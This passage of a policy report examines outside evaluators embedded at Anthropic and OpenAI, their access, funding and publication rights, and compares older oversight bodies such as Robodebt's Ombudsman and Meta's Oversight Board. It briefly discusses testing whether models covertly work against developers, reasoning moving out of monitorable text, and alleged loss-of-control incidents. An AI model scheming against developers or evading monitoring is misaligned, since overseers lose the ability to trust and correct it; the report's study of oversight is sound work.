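METR and Anthropic had tried parts of this arrangement before. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using evidence that included internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For a later review, METR (2026), Anthropic supplied the unredacted text of its report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR gave its opinion of the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. In both reviews, METR criticised an argument that Anthropic had made, whereas assessors with access to internal systems can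 look for problems that the company didn't think to mention.

Most evaluators will get less than METR. Reuters describes three tiers:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions in public.
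- In the third, they have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and Anthropic will consider expanding its rights afterwards. A trial period is reasonable when neither side knows how the other works, but it also gives a new evaluator a reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic will have read the review when it decides.

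Excluding architecture could matter for safety. For example, a new design might move part of a model's reasoning out of readable text, which would make the model harder to monitor. METR might notice the effect in the model's behaviour, but it would have trouble explaining the cause or predicting whether the next model would be worse.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch. The daily work may be similar, but Anthropic chose METR and offered these terms voluntarily, while banks don't choose their inspectors.

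### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give narrower access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

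Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking four claims: that training did not reward models for working covertly against their developers, that models do not do so even in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. OpenAI will provide selected models, checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour and the computing power for independent tests. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

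UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Apollo might need OpenAI's permission to investigate a suspicious pattern that seemed to begin in an older model. OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

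METR's first assessment concerns misaligned behaviour (actions that go against the developers' intentions) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, examine checkpoints and records of the model's behaviour, and design experiments. METR had proposed that developers let it study their internal incidents more generally, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive", Mother Jones reports. OpenAI says only that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR, and the agreement for the second, which covers OpenAI's monitoring, is preliminary.

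Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, with access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help to monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A company that helps to debug a training run is poorly placed to judge the result as an outsider, though Goodfire's work may well make models safer.

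The table compares the pilot with four of the later arrangements. "Not reported" means the answer is in neither the companies' quoted announcements nor the press coverage.

| | METR pilot, four developers | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI, first assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor may see | Most capable internal models, raw reasoning, non-public information | Roughly what risk teams see, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records; approved staff | Checkpoints, behaviour records and monitoring records from one training run |
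| For how long | One-month assessment window | Not reported | One review | Four months | Not reported |
| Who pays | METR, from donations; companies supply model access | METR, from donations | Not reported | Fee not reported; OpenAI supplies computing power | METR, from donations |
| Who sets the questions | METR, after discussing the process with companies | METR | Anthropic's report sets the subject | Four claims agreed in advance | METR, within the chosen run |
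| Who approves publication | METR; companies approve use of their non-public information | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic | Apollo, subject to redactions and a rule on staff statements | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| How readers learn of redactions | Only if METR considers them highly relevant | METR can describe and contest them | Not reported | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions | OpenAI says evaluators can disclose major ones |

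METR, a nonprofit, has much broader access at Anthropic than at OpenAI, so its skills or reputation can't explain the difference. Its reports also may not all rest on evidence of the same quality. A finding of "no serious problems" after six people have used Anthropic's internal systems would mean more than the same finding about a single training run at OpenAI.

### How much access should outsiders have?

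The companies worry mainly about leaking trade secrets. Training methods can be very valuable to competitors, and an assessor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas between them. A contract can require confidentiality, but a company may never discover who breached it.

Each additional organisation with access to an unreleased model is also another target for thieves. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key to public AI models. In the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that no sensitive information was obtained. Outside tests can also cause accidents. After incidents in other organisations' cybersecurity tests of its models, OpenAI said it would review how it approves requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and when a test must stop.

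Customer data raises a further objection, since people who confide in a chatbot haven't agreed to let a nonprofit read their conversations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may choose the timing and depth of an outside assessment based on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. This is sensible for routine updates, but it leaves the decision to the company being assessed. If that company underestimates a risk, it will also underestimate how much access assessors need to find it.

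Assessors argue that narrow access makes them rely on the developer's idea of where the problems are. METR wants access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions. An employee who notices an odd test result can open the code, rerun the test and ask the person who wrote it, while an assessor with a fixed list of files has to know what she needs before she has seen the problem.

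Secrecy can also be a reason to let assessors in. Apollo Research points out that an independent party can examine sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claim more credible while the material stays confidential. Apollo concedes that developers will always know their own training runs better than outsiders do. But detecting models that scheme against their developers takes different skills from building them, and an evaluator that works for many companies can spread the cost of developing those skills across them.

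A ban on working at two developers at once would weaken that last argument. Each evaluator would need a separate team for each client, or would lose what it could learn by comparing clients. A narrower rule could bar individual researchers from moving between companies for some months but let their organisation work at both.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator may need to hide its test questions from the developer, because a model trained on them would get a misleadingly good score. An assessor who works on a company laptop may struggle to keep her questions private, so employee-like access isn't better in every respect.

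The case for limiting assessors' access is strongest for material that has little bearing on risk, such as customers' names or the wording of legal advice. It is weaker for training methods and internal incidents, because assessors may need the same information that competitors want. A company could let assessors read this material on site but restrict copying to protect its secrets. It would then need separate reasons to limit what assessors publish.

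### What employees can tell an assessor

Documents rarely show which test result surprised the team or which warning a manager ignored. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees help outside researchers find what they are missing. Von Arx said only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, Boise State Public Radio reports.

OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can talk to, and Apollo can suggest others. If an employee who hasn't been selected approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

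Suppose an engineer on the approved list tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was switched off for two weeks in August. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records, provided the agreement covers those weeks and that model. If it finds the gap, it can publish. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't include the engineer's account.

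The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts, and a published error would damage both organisations. But OpenAI also learns from a request for attestation that somebody has talked. If only three people on the approved list worked on the monitoring tool, the company can guess who it was. OpenAI could reduce this risk by promising in writing not to look for the source.

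Such risks became much more vivid when OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the week before they published their accounts on 8 October 2026. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

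Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang's case had less to do with assessors. She wrote that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access.

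OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found that the three fired safety researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

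Outsiders can't tell which version is true. OpenAI has not published its evidence, citing the privacy of employment matters, and METR declined to comment. Both sides have an interest in being believed, the former employees to show that they did nothing wrong and OpenAI to show that it doesn't punish critics. Both versions could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

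Balesni and Korbak worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but METR was among the four assessors OpenAI announced in November. They also warned of a chilling effect on former colleagues, which is harder to check because there is no record of the conversations employees avoid. Still, an engineer who has read about Korbak's case and doesn't know which rule he broke, if any, will probably say less than the rules allow.

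A clear instruction from the company would help, because an employee who later faces an accusation could point to it. Anthropic, for example, encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, so that an engineer could speak without a manager present. Neither measure closes the gap in protection that SB 53's whistleblower provisions leave for people who talk to assessors.

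Companies may worry about lawsuits as well as secrets. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November announcement, alleging some 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A formal attestation or an employee's remark to an assessor could become evidence in such a case, so a company's lawyers have a reason to keep the list of approved employees short, even if its researchers would prefer open discussion.

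### Who pays the assessors

METR accepts no payment for its assessments. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. It does accept model access and tokens (free use of the models) from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

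Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, the consultancy's AI business. The planned work includes testing models' capabilities, attacking their safeguards and checking whether they behave as intended. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* reports that critics who doubted a consultancy was qualified ridiculed the choice. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who wants much more standardised qualifications for evaluators.

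Unlike METR, Faculty has a financial reason to avoid offending its clients, because a paying client can decline to hire it again. But payment can support a larger team than donations would, and a contract could require the assessor to deliver a report by a fixed date. Donors' opinions about AI may also influence what a nonprofit chooses to study.

METR's pilot suggests that refusing fees removes only part of the pressure on an assessor, since METR still needed the companies to let it back in. $71 million can pay for researchers and processors, but not for access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. The common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would have the same limitation unless its managers also chose the assessors and developers had to let them in.

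## Review bodies for algorithms in government, health care and social media: case studies

Embedded assessors started work at frontier developers only in 2026, so nobody knows how much access they will keep after a damaging finding or a change of management. Bodies that review other kinds of algorithms have a longer record, and five of them are documented well enough to show what rights each had, what it saw, who paid for it and what resulted from its work. Two are in New York City, and the others reviewed an Australian welfare scheme, a health care company and a social media company.

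### New York City's task force

In August 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca introduced a bill on the algorithms that city agencies use to target services, impose penalties and guide policing. It would have required agencies to publish the source code and let the public test it. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people game the systems. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) describes how the bill was then narrowed. A later draft required only a public list of the systems and their purposes, and a plan for releasing technical details. The version that the council passed 47 to 0 in December required no disclosure and instead created an advisory Automated Decision Systems Task Force.

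Richardson worked at the AI Now Institute, whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force, so this account comes from one side of a dispute. The official report and testimony from two other members support its main points.

The law listed six subjects for the task force, including how a person could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the public could judge each system. It gave the task force 18 months but no money and no right to see any system. It also exempted from disclosure proprietary information and anything whose release would break a law or interfere with policing (reprinted in New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019).

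The mayor appointed 17 members and three chairs, none of whom were paid for the work. Nine of the 20 worked for the city, including all three chairs. Some came from the departments that ran the systems in question, such as the police. City staff provided the research and administrative support.

Eleven months after the appointments, two academic members of the task force, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), told the council in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* that the city had not identified a single system to the task force despite numerous requests. The day before the hearing, the city had suggested that it might provide two examples, but gave no date. Early in 2019, it had also made the task force stop developing "ADS Cards", forms on which the people who built or operated a system would describe it. The two academics found the reasons for this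 unclear.

At the same hearing, the chairs acknowledged that the task force had not reviewed any city systems or agreed on what counted as one. Richardson reports that the city did not plan to give the task force or the public a list of these systems.

The city cited privacy and security, and it also had a point about the law's definition, which covered any computerised algorithm that helps to make a decision. That could include a spreadsheet that adds up a column, so a complete list might have been endless. But a few examples would have been enough to start with, and Stoyanovich and Barocas argued that nobody could weigh privacy against openness without basic facts about an actual system. Some task force members thought it hard to choose examples without a workable definition, which was itself hard to write without examples.

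The two academics asked the council to give members a legal right to request information if the city still refused. The city eventually arranged a legal review and showed the task force four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments. The city first offered examples one day before a public hearing, so publicity may have achieved more than the members' private requests.

In its November 2019 report, the task force recommended a central body to guide agencies, with enough staff and money for the job, but members could not agree on whether it should have enforcement powers. According to the report, reaching consensus sometimes meant making recommendations more general. The mayor created the post of algorithms management and policy officer the day the report came out.

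The list that members had asked for is still incomplete. In 2026 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found that the city had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. By law, a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability should have opened by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools and evaluate their risks. City Hall has budgeted six posts for the office, whereas the task force had none. By August, City Hall had announced nothing further.

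### An enforcer that had the records

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has much stronger powers than the task force. It enforces Local Law 144, which covers employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. These employers must commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary on their websites, where the department can read it without having to request it. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

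DiNapoli's office examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement ineffective. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm DLA Piper. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though both were available to it.

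The department relied mainly on complaints but received few. When the state auditors made test complaints to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

The department blamed limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found, so nobody has established how many of the 17 were actual violations.

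Scarce resources explain some of this. A department that receives few complaints has a weak case for more staff, and without more staff it has little reason to encourage complaints. But scarce resources don't explain why the department ignored experts the city already employed.

The law's definition also keeps cases from reaching the department. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer that decides it uses its software in none of these ways publishes no audit, and a department that waits for complaints may never find out. Green described a similar weakness in laws that restrict only "solely" automated decisions.

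### Robodebt and the Commonwealth Ombudsman

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation to claim back welfare payments. It relied mainly on income averaging, which spread a person's earnings evenly over the period being assessed. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of full-time work and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight of the year, so the student appears to have hidden income while on benefits and to owe money. Between 2016 and 2019 the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*.

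In 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services obtained legal advice that income averaging would be unlawful in the form that another department, Human Services, had proposed. Human Services went on to run the scheme.

In early 2017, as concern about the scheme grew, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office handles complaints about federal departments, opened an investigation on his own initiative. On 19 February the office asked Social Services for information, and the department left the 2014 advice out of its response. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, had decided to withhold the advice. Government News' *DSS public servants involved in deception of ombudsman* quotes the finding that this was "an attempt to conceal critical information from the Ombudsman".

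After a second inquiry, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) similarly concludes that Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by omitting the advice and by making statements she knew were misleading in reply to a second request. The commission did not refer her for prosecution. It found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because courts can't use some of what it learned from its interviews.

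The Ombudsman's 2017 report identified flaws in the robodebt scheme but did not call income averaging unlawful, as The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) notes. The withheld advice only partly explains this omission, because the Ombudsman's office had drafted a passage on legality and then left it out. The Royal Commission held that the acting Ombudsman had taken none of the steps open to him to resolve the legal question, and that he should still have published the passage.

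It also found that his investigation "did more harm than good". According to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT public*, those who wanted the scheme to continue could use the report to deflect criticism. Green's worry about false reassurance applied here to a national watchdog.

His timing was good. The Australian Government's *Government Response* repeats the Royal Commission's finding that the scheme's "unfairness, probable illegality and cruelty became apparent" at the beginning of 2017. A clear finding in spring 2017 might have spared people more than two years of unlawful debts.

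The Ombudsman had asked for the right material but could not tell that a document was missing from the reply. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme uncovered the omission in 2023, when it questioned witnesses. An overseer can reduce this risk by having a named official confirm in writing that a reply is complete, or by sending its own staff to search the files. Both measures help only if the overseer is willing to publish what it finds. The Royal Commission's report (2023) grouped the Ombudsman with the lawyers involved, a review tribunal and the Information Commissioner's office as checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme.

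### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, launched a health division in February 2016 to work with Britain's National Health Service. Its app, Streams, helped clinicians identify acute kidney injury. DeepMind recruited nine outsiders, who met quarterly, to scrutinise the division. Their chair, Julian Huppert, wrote in the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's 2018 report that he knew of only one similar panel at another company.

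The reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreements. They could choose their own subjects, talk to the press and see any information they wanted except confidential patient data. According to a reviewer's account in the Trust & Technology Initiative's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, and the company had no say in the text. METR's agreement with Anthropic a decade later is more restrictive, because Anthropic can require some redactions.

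DeepMind gave the reviewers a budget of £50,000, but they spent £59,315 in the first year they reported on, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. Overspending by almost a fifth suggests that the company did not hold them strictly to the limit. The money paid for outside studies. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) published reports on the Streams app, head and neck cancer, and patient and public involvement.

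The company answered the reviewers' findings point by point. In its reply to their first report, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers Annual Report 2017* (2017), it promised to start logging every access by people or machines to the patient data it stored, and to help hospitals with reports on that access. Overseers need this sort of log, though it was still only planned at the time.

Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'* (2018) reports that the reviewers told the company to be more open about how it made money. Their willingness to publicly criticize DeepMind is fairly good evidence of their independence. It is weaker evidence of their influence, because they could advise and publish but could not stop the company from introducing an app in a hospital.

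That June, King (2018) wrote on the company's behalf, in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". In November DeepMind announced that the team behind Streams would join Google, and the panel ended. The aim may not have been to silence the reviewers, since the DeepMind division they examined was being absorbed into a much larger company. But the move raised a new question about how close patients' data would come to Google's other businesses, and the panel best placed to examine it no longer existed.

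DeepMind could have prevented this by promising, when it set up the panel, that any company taking over the work would keep the reviewers for a fixed period. A more modest promise would have guaranteed the reviewers time and money for a final report on the takeover.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched the Oversight Board in 2019. The Board has 21 members and rules on whether Meta should leave a post up or take it down. Meta must obey these rulings. For example, Meta removed a video in which the Taiwanese authorities warned against scams, and restored it after the Board overturned the removal.

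The Board also makes general recommendations, which Meta is free to reject. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two Board members, reports more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The figure does not show how many of these Meta would have adopted anyway, or whether the ones it rejected would have burdened it most.

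Users post billions of items on Meta's platforms every day, so the Board's 200 binding rulings matter mainly as examples. The Board depends on its recommendations, which Meta does not have to follow, to change how the company treats everyone else's posts.

The Board is funded through a trust to which Meta is the only contributor. The trust gives the Board some protection from losing money over an unwelcome ruling, but Meta can still decline to contribute again. Meta also chose many of the first members. One of the Board's founding members writes in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) that the Board now does its own recruiting.

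The Board relies on Meta for information too. In October 2021 it complained publicly that the company, then called Facebook, had not been fully forthcoming about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users an extra layer of review. Facebook had told the Board that cross-check applied to only a small number of decisions, and later admitted that this wording could be misleading. The Board could not have asked precise questions about a programme whose size it didn't know. But it could publish its complaint, a protection some of Anthropic's outside evaluators lack.

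### Should AI companies copy the Board?

Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies should set up similar bodies now because legislation takes too long. They want each body to have funding that the company cannot take back, and members with fixed, staggered terms whom the company can remove only for good cause. The body would publish its reasoning and apply standards that the company can't change at its convenience. The company would respond publicly to each of the body's decisions and recommendations.

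They measure Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust against this list. Trust-appointed directors now hold a majority on the company's board, which the two writers welcome. However, Anthropic has not published the Trust's governing agreement. Trustees also serve only one-year terms, so a trustee who hopes for another term has a reason to avoid displeasing whoever decides on it.

The founding member agrees that AI companies need outside bodies with binding powers, but concedes several criticisms. Company funding is a vulnerability, so an industry-wide fund should replace it. The members include too many lawyers and too many people from North America and Europe. The most serious criticism is that a body is too slow for AI if it takes up individual cases only after the harm has occurred.

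Speed matters so much because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, whereas Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, though perhaps too late for its news to be useful. The Board's approach suits internal deployment even less, because its cases start with posts that users can see and dispute.

Supporters can answer that the body need not wait for appeals. The founding member would give it a mandate and resources to anticipate risks, and Yoshino and Lemos want it to have a duty to act. But it would still depend on the company for test results and logs, and the cross-check dispute suggests that a company won't always volunteer the information it has. The Board is a better model for user complaints, such as those about an account an AI company closed or an answer its chatbot refused to give, because the decision and the person affected are easy to identify.

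### How the five bodies compare

| Body | What it could see | Money | Power over decisions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York task force | Four systems, late in its work | No budget or pay; help from city staff | Advice | The city controlled the information and appointed the members |
| New York's consumer department | Published audits; few complaints | City budget, which it called too small | Fines | It did not use its procedures or the city's experts |
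| Commonwealth Ombudsman | What departments sent in reply to requests | Public funds | Advice and publication | A department withheld legal advice; he left out his own doubts |
| DeepMind's reviewers | Everything except patient data | £50,000 a year from the company | Advice and publication | They had no protection when the company reorganised |
| Meta's Oversight Board | What Meta supplied | A trust that only Meta funds | Binding rulings on single posts | Narrow scope and incomplete information |

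The cases illustrate several of the mechanisms that theory predicts. Administrators filtered the information that reviewers received in New York, in Canberra and, by the Oversight Board's account, at Meta. The scope of review is narrow for the Oversight Board, which is limited to single posts, and under the hiring law, which covers only tools that dominate a decision. Too little money may have weakened the consumer department. DeepMind's reviewers had information, money and the freedom to publish, but they depended on the company for their existence.

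Robodebt is the only case in which an official inquiry found that someone had intended to mislead the overseer. New York's officials gave legal reasons for withholding information, and those reasons may have been sincere. The consumer department caused much of the damage to its own work, and there is no sign that employers were involved in that.

Each protection worked against some threats and failed against others. The Ombudsman's office has its basis in an act of parliament, so no department could close it, but a single official could withhold a document from it. DeepMind, by contrast, opened its files to its reviewers but could end their work by reorganising. A trust and the ability to recruit its own members help protect Meta's Board from pressure, but they don't give it better information. None of the five bodies had both wide access to inside information and the power to stop a system.

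These cases can't show how common each problem is, because failures produce more documents than successes do. Australia held a Royal Commission because Robodebt had hurt so many people, just as Britain held an inquiry into the faulty Horizon accounting records that the Post Office had used to prosecute its branch managers. A reviewer who persuades a hospital to fix an app may leave only a line in the minutes of a meeting. The cases also can't show what would have happened if one thing had been different. For example, the Ombudsman might have left legality out of his report even if he had received the 2014 advice.

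## Surveys and audits of older oversight offices

Surveys can show how often administrators strip a role of its real power if many people hold the same role under the same rules. That isn't yet true of AI overseers, but some older offices have existed long enough to study. Three are especially relevant because a law or a public supervisor backs their access to information: data protection officers in Europe, inspectors general in the US government, and the staff who check banks' statistical models.

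### What European law promises a data protection officer

A data protection officer (DPO) checks whether an organisation handles personal data lawfully. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018, requires one at public bodies and at companies whose core business involves monitoring people or processing sensitive data on a large scale. By 2023 more than 700,000 organisations had registered an officer.

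Article 38 sets out the officer's guarantees. The organisation must involve her "properly and in a timely manner" in every data protection issue and give her the resources and access she needs. It may not instruct her on how to do the work, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management, and her other duties must not conflict with this role. Article 39 lists her tasks, which include advising the organisation, monitoring its compliance and cooperating with the national data protection authority.

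These articles cover most of what an overseer needs, but the officer can only advise and can't stop anything, even when an organisation might break the law by ignoring her. If the organisation breaks the rules on her position, the authority can fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What 25 authorities found

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated whether data protection officers had what they are legally entitled to. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together, published the results in January 2024 as *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*. Most authorities used a common questionnaire about officers' training, tasks, working hours, budget, access to information and reporting line. They sent it to 61,962 recipients and received 17,490 replies,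 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers.

The share of respondents who considered the officer's resources sufficient ranged from 38% in one country to 100% in others, with a national average of about 69%. Where an authority questioned only private companies, 91% on average called the resources sufficient, compared with 66% where it questioned only public bodies. Public-sector officers were also about half as likely as private-sector officers to have a budget. In the median country, only 47% of officers with a budget managed it themselves. One authority pointed out that an officer whose employer controls her budget may hesitate to criticise the employer for fear of a cut.

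Many data protection officers had duties that could conflict. In the median country, 17% of respondents said the officer took part in decisions about how to process personal data. About 33% said the officer drafted or carried out impact assessments, the studies of a project's privacy risks on which the officer is supposed to give independent advice. One authority also found law firms that served as a client's data protection officer and defended the same client in court over data protection.

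The US government allows a similar combination of duties for AI. Since 2024, its agencies have had to name chief AI officers, who both promote the use of AI and manage its risks. An agency can give the job to its chief information officer, who may then have to judge the risks of a system she bought.

On average, 17% of respondents said that the officer was not expected to report to the highest level of management, and in four countries the figure was at least 30%. The most common answer was that the officer reported once or twice a year. At least one authority saw organisation charts that connected the officer to top management only by a dotted line.

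Retaliation seemed rare. Between 0% and 4% of respondents, depending on the country, said an officer had been dismissed or otherwise penalized for doing the job. In the median country, 14% said the officer received instructions on how to carry out her tasks, which Article 38 forbids.

Some authorities had already acted on such breaches. Between 2020 and 2023 the Belgian authority issued eight decisions on the officer's role, covering issues such as conflicts of interest, weak support and missing reports to top management. The Czech authority audited government ministries and found that the foreign ministry had violated the rules on involving and supporting its officer. Poland's authority fined an organisation in a case that included a failure to involve the officer in data processing.

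### Who filled in the questionnaire

Organisations completed 86% of the questionnaires, and the EDPB warns that they may have given more favourable answers than their officers would have. Officers gave less favourable answers than organisations did on three questions relevant to access. The figures are averages of the national results.

| Answer | Replies from organisations | Replies from officers |
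|---|---|---|
| The officer always has enough information | 55% | 40% |
| The organisation involves or consults the officer every time | 28% | 21% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions very well | 61% | 47% |

Sixteen authorities wrote to organisations, seven to officers and only two to both, so the columns largely describe different countries, and the differences between them don't directly measure exaggeration. Fear of the regulator may also have affected the answers about compliance, which were generally more positive in countries where they formed part of a formal investigation than in those with anonymous mass surveys.

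More than 70% of recipients didn't reply, and organisations that neglect their officers have little reason to report it. The EDPB also averaged national percentages, so an authority with ten replies counted as much as one with 10,257. Recipients weren't asked how large their organisations were, although a part-time officer may be enough for a small school and wholly inadequate for an insurer.

The EDPB called the results "encouraging" in its press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), because most respondents said that officers had the means to do their work. It added that too many officers still lacked them. Ten national authorities considered their results broadly satisfactory, while four judged awareness and compliance low or insufficient. France's authority, the CNIL, reports in *The role and resources of the data protection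 officer* that its own investigations led to a positive overall assessment but found several infringements.

### When officers answer for themselves

A survey by the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations (CEDPO), a group of data protection officers' associations, has the opposite bias. *In the DPO's Own Words* (Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues) reports the answers of 1,120 officers, most of them in Germany or France, to an anonymous questionnaire in April and May 2024. CEDPO campaigns for officers, about half of the respondents belonged to one of its affiliates, and people with a grievance may have been more eager to take part.

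Only 45% of respondents thought their resources were sufficient, compared with the EDPB's average of about 69%. A third said their independence had never been compromised. About 41% had experienced some form of pressure, such as worrying about their jobs, fearing a reaction from management or receiving instructions. 26% had to go through their direct manager before telling top management that they disagreed with a decision.

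On questions of fact, however, the two surveys agree well. In CEDPO's survey, 16% of officers said that no report to the highest level was necessary, almost the same as the EDPB's 17%. About 24% managed their own budget and nearly half had none, so a little under half of those with a budget controlled it, close to the EDPB's median of 47%. Asking officers whether their resources are sufficient leaves much more room for pride, loyalty or frustration to affect the answer than asking whether they have a budget.

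German officers were the most satisfied with their legal protection, with about 39% saying that the GDPR protected them sufficiently, compared with 22% overall. Germany also has its own law, under which an employer that must have an officer can generally dismiss her only for a serious reason. That may explain some of the difference, though German officers also tend to be more experienced.

### What the officers see of AI

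CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026) reports a more recent survey of 2,390 data protection officers in France, conducted in November 2025. For more than seven years, the law had required organisations to give these officers resources, but 66% had no budget and 77% worked without a team. Of those employed by an organisation or shared between several, 85% did the job part-time, and most spent no more than a quarter of their working hours on it.

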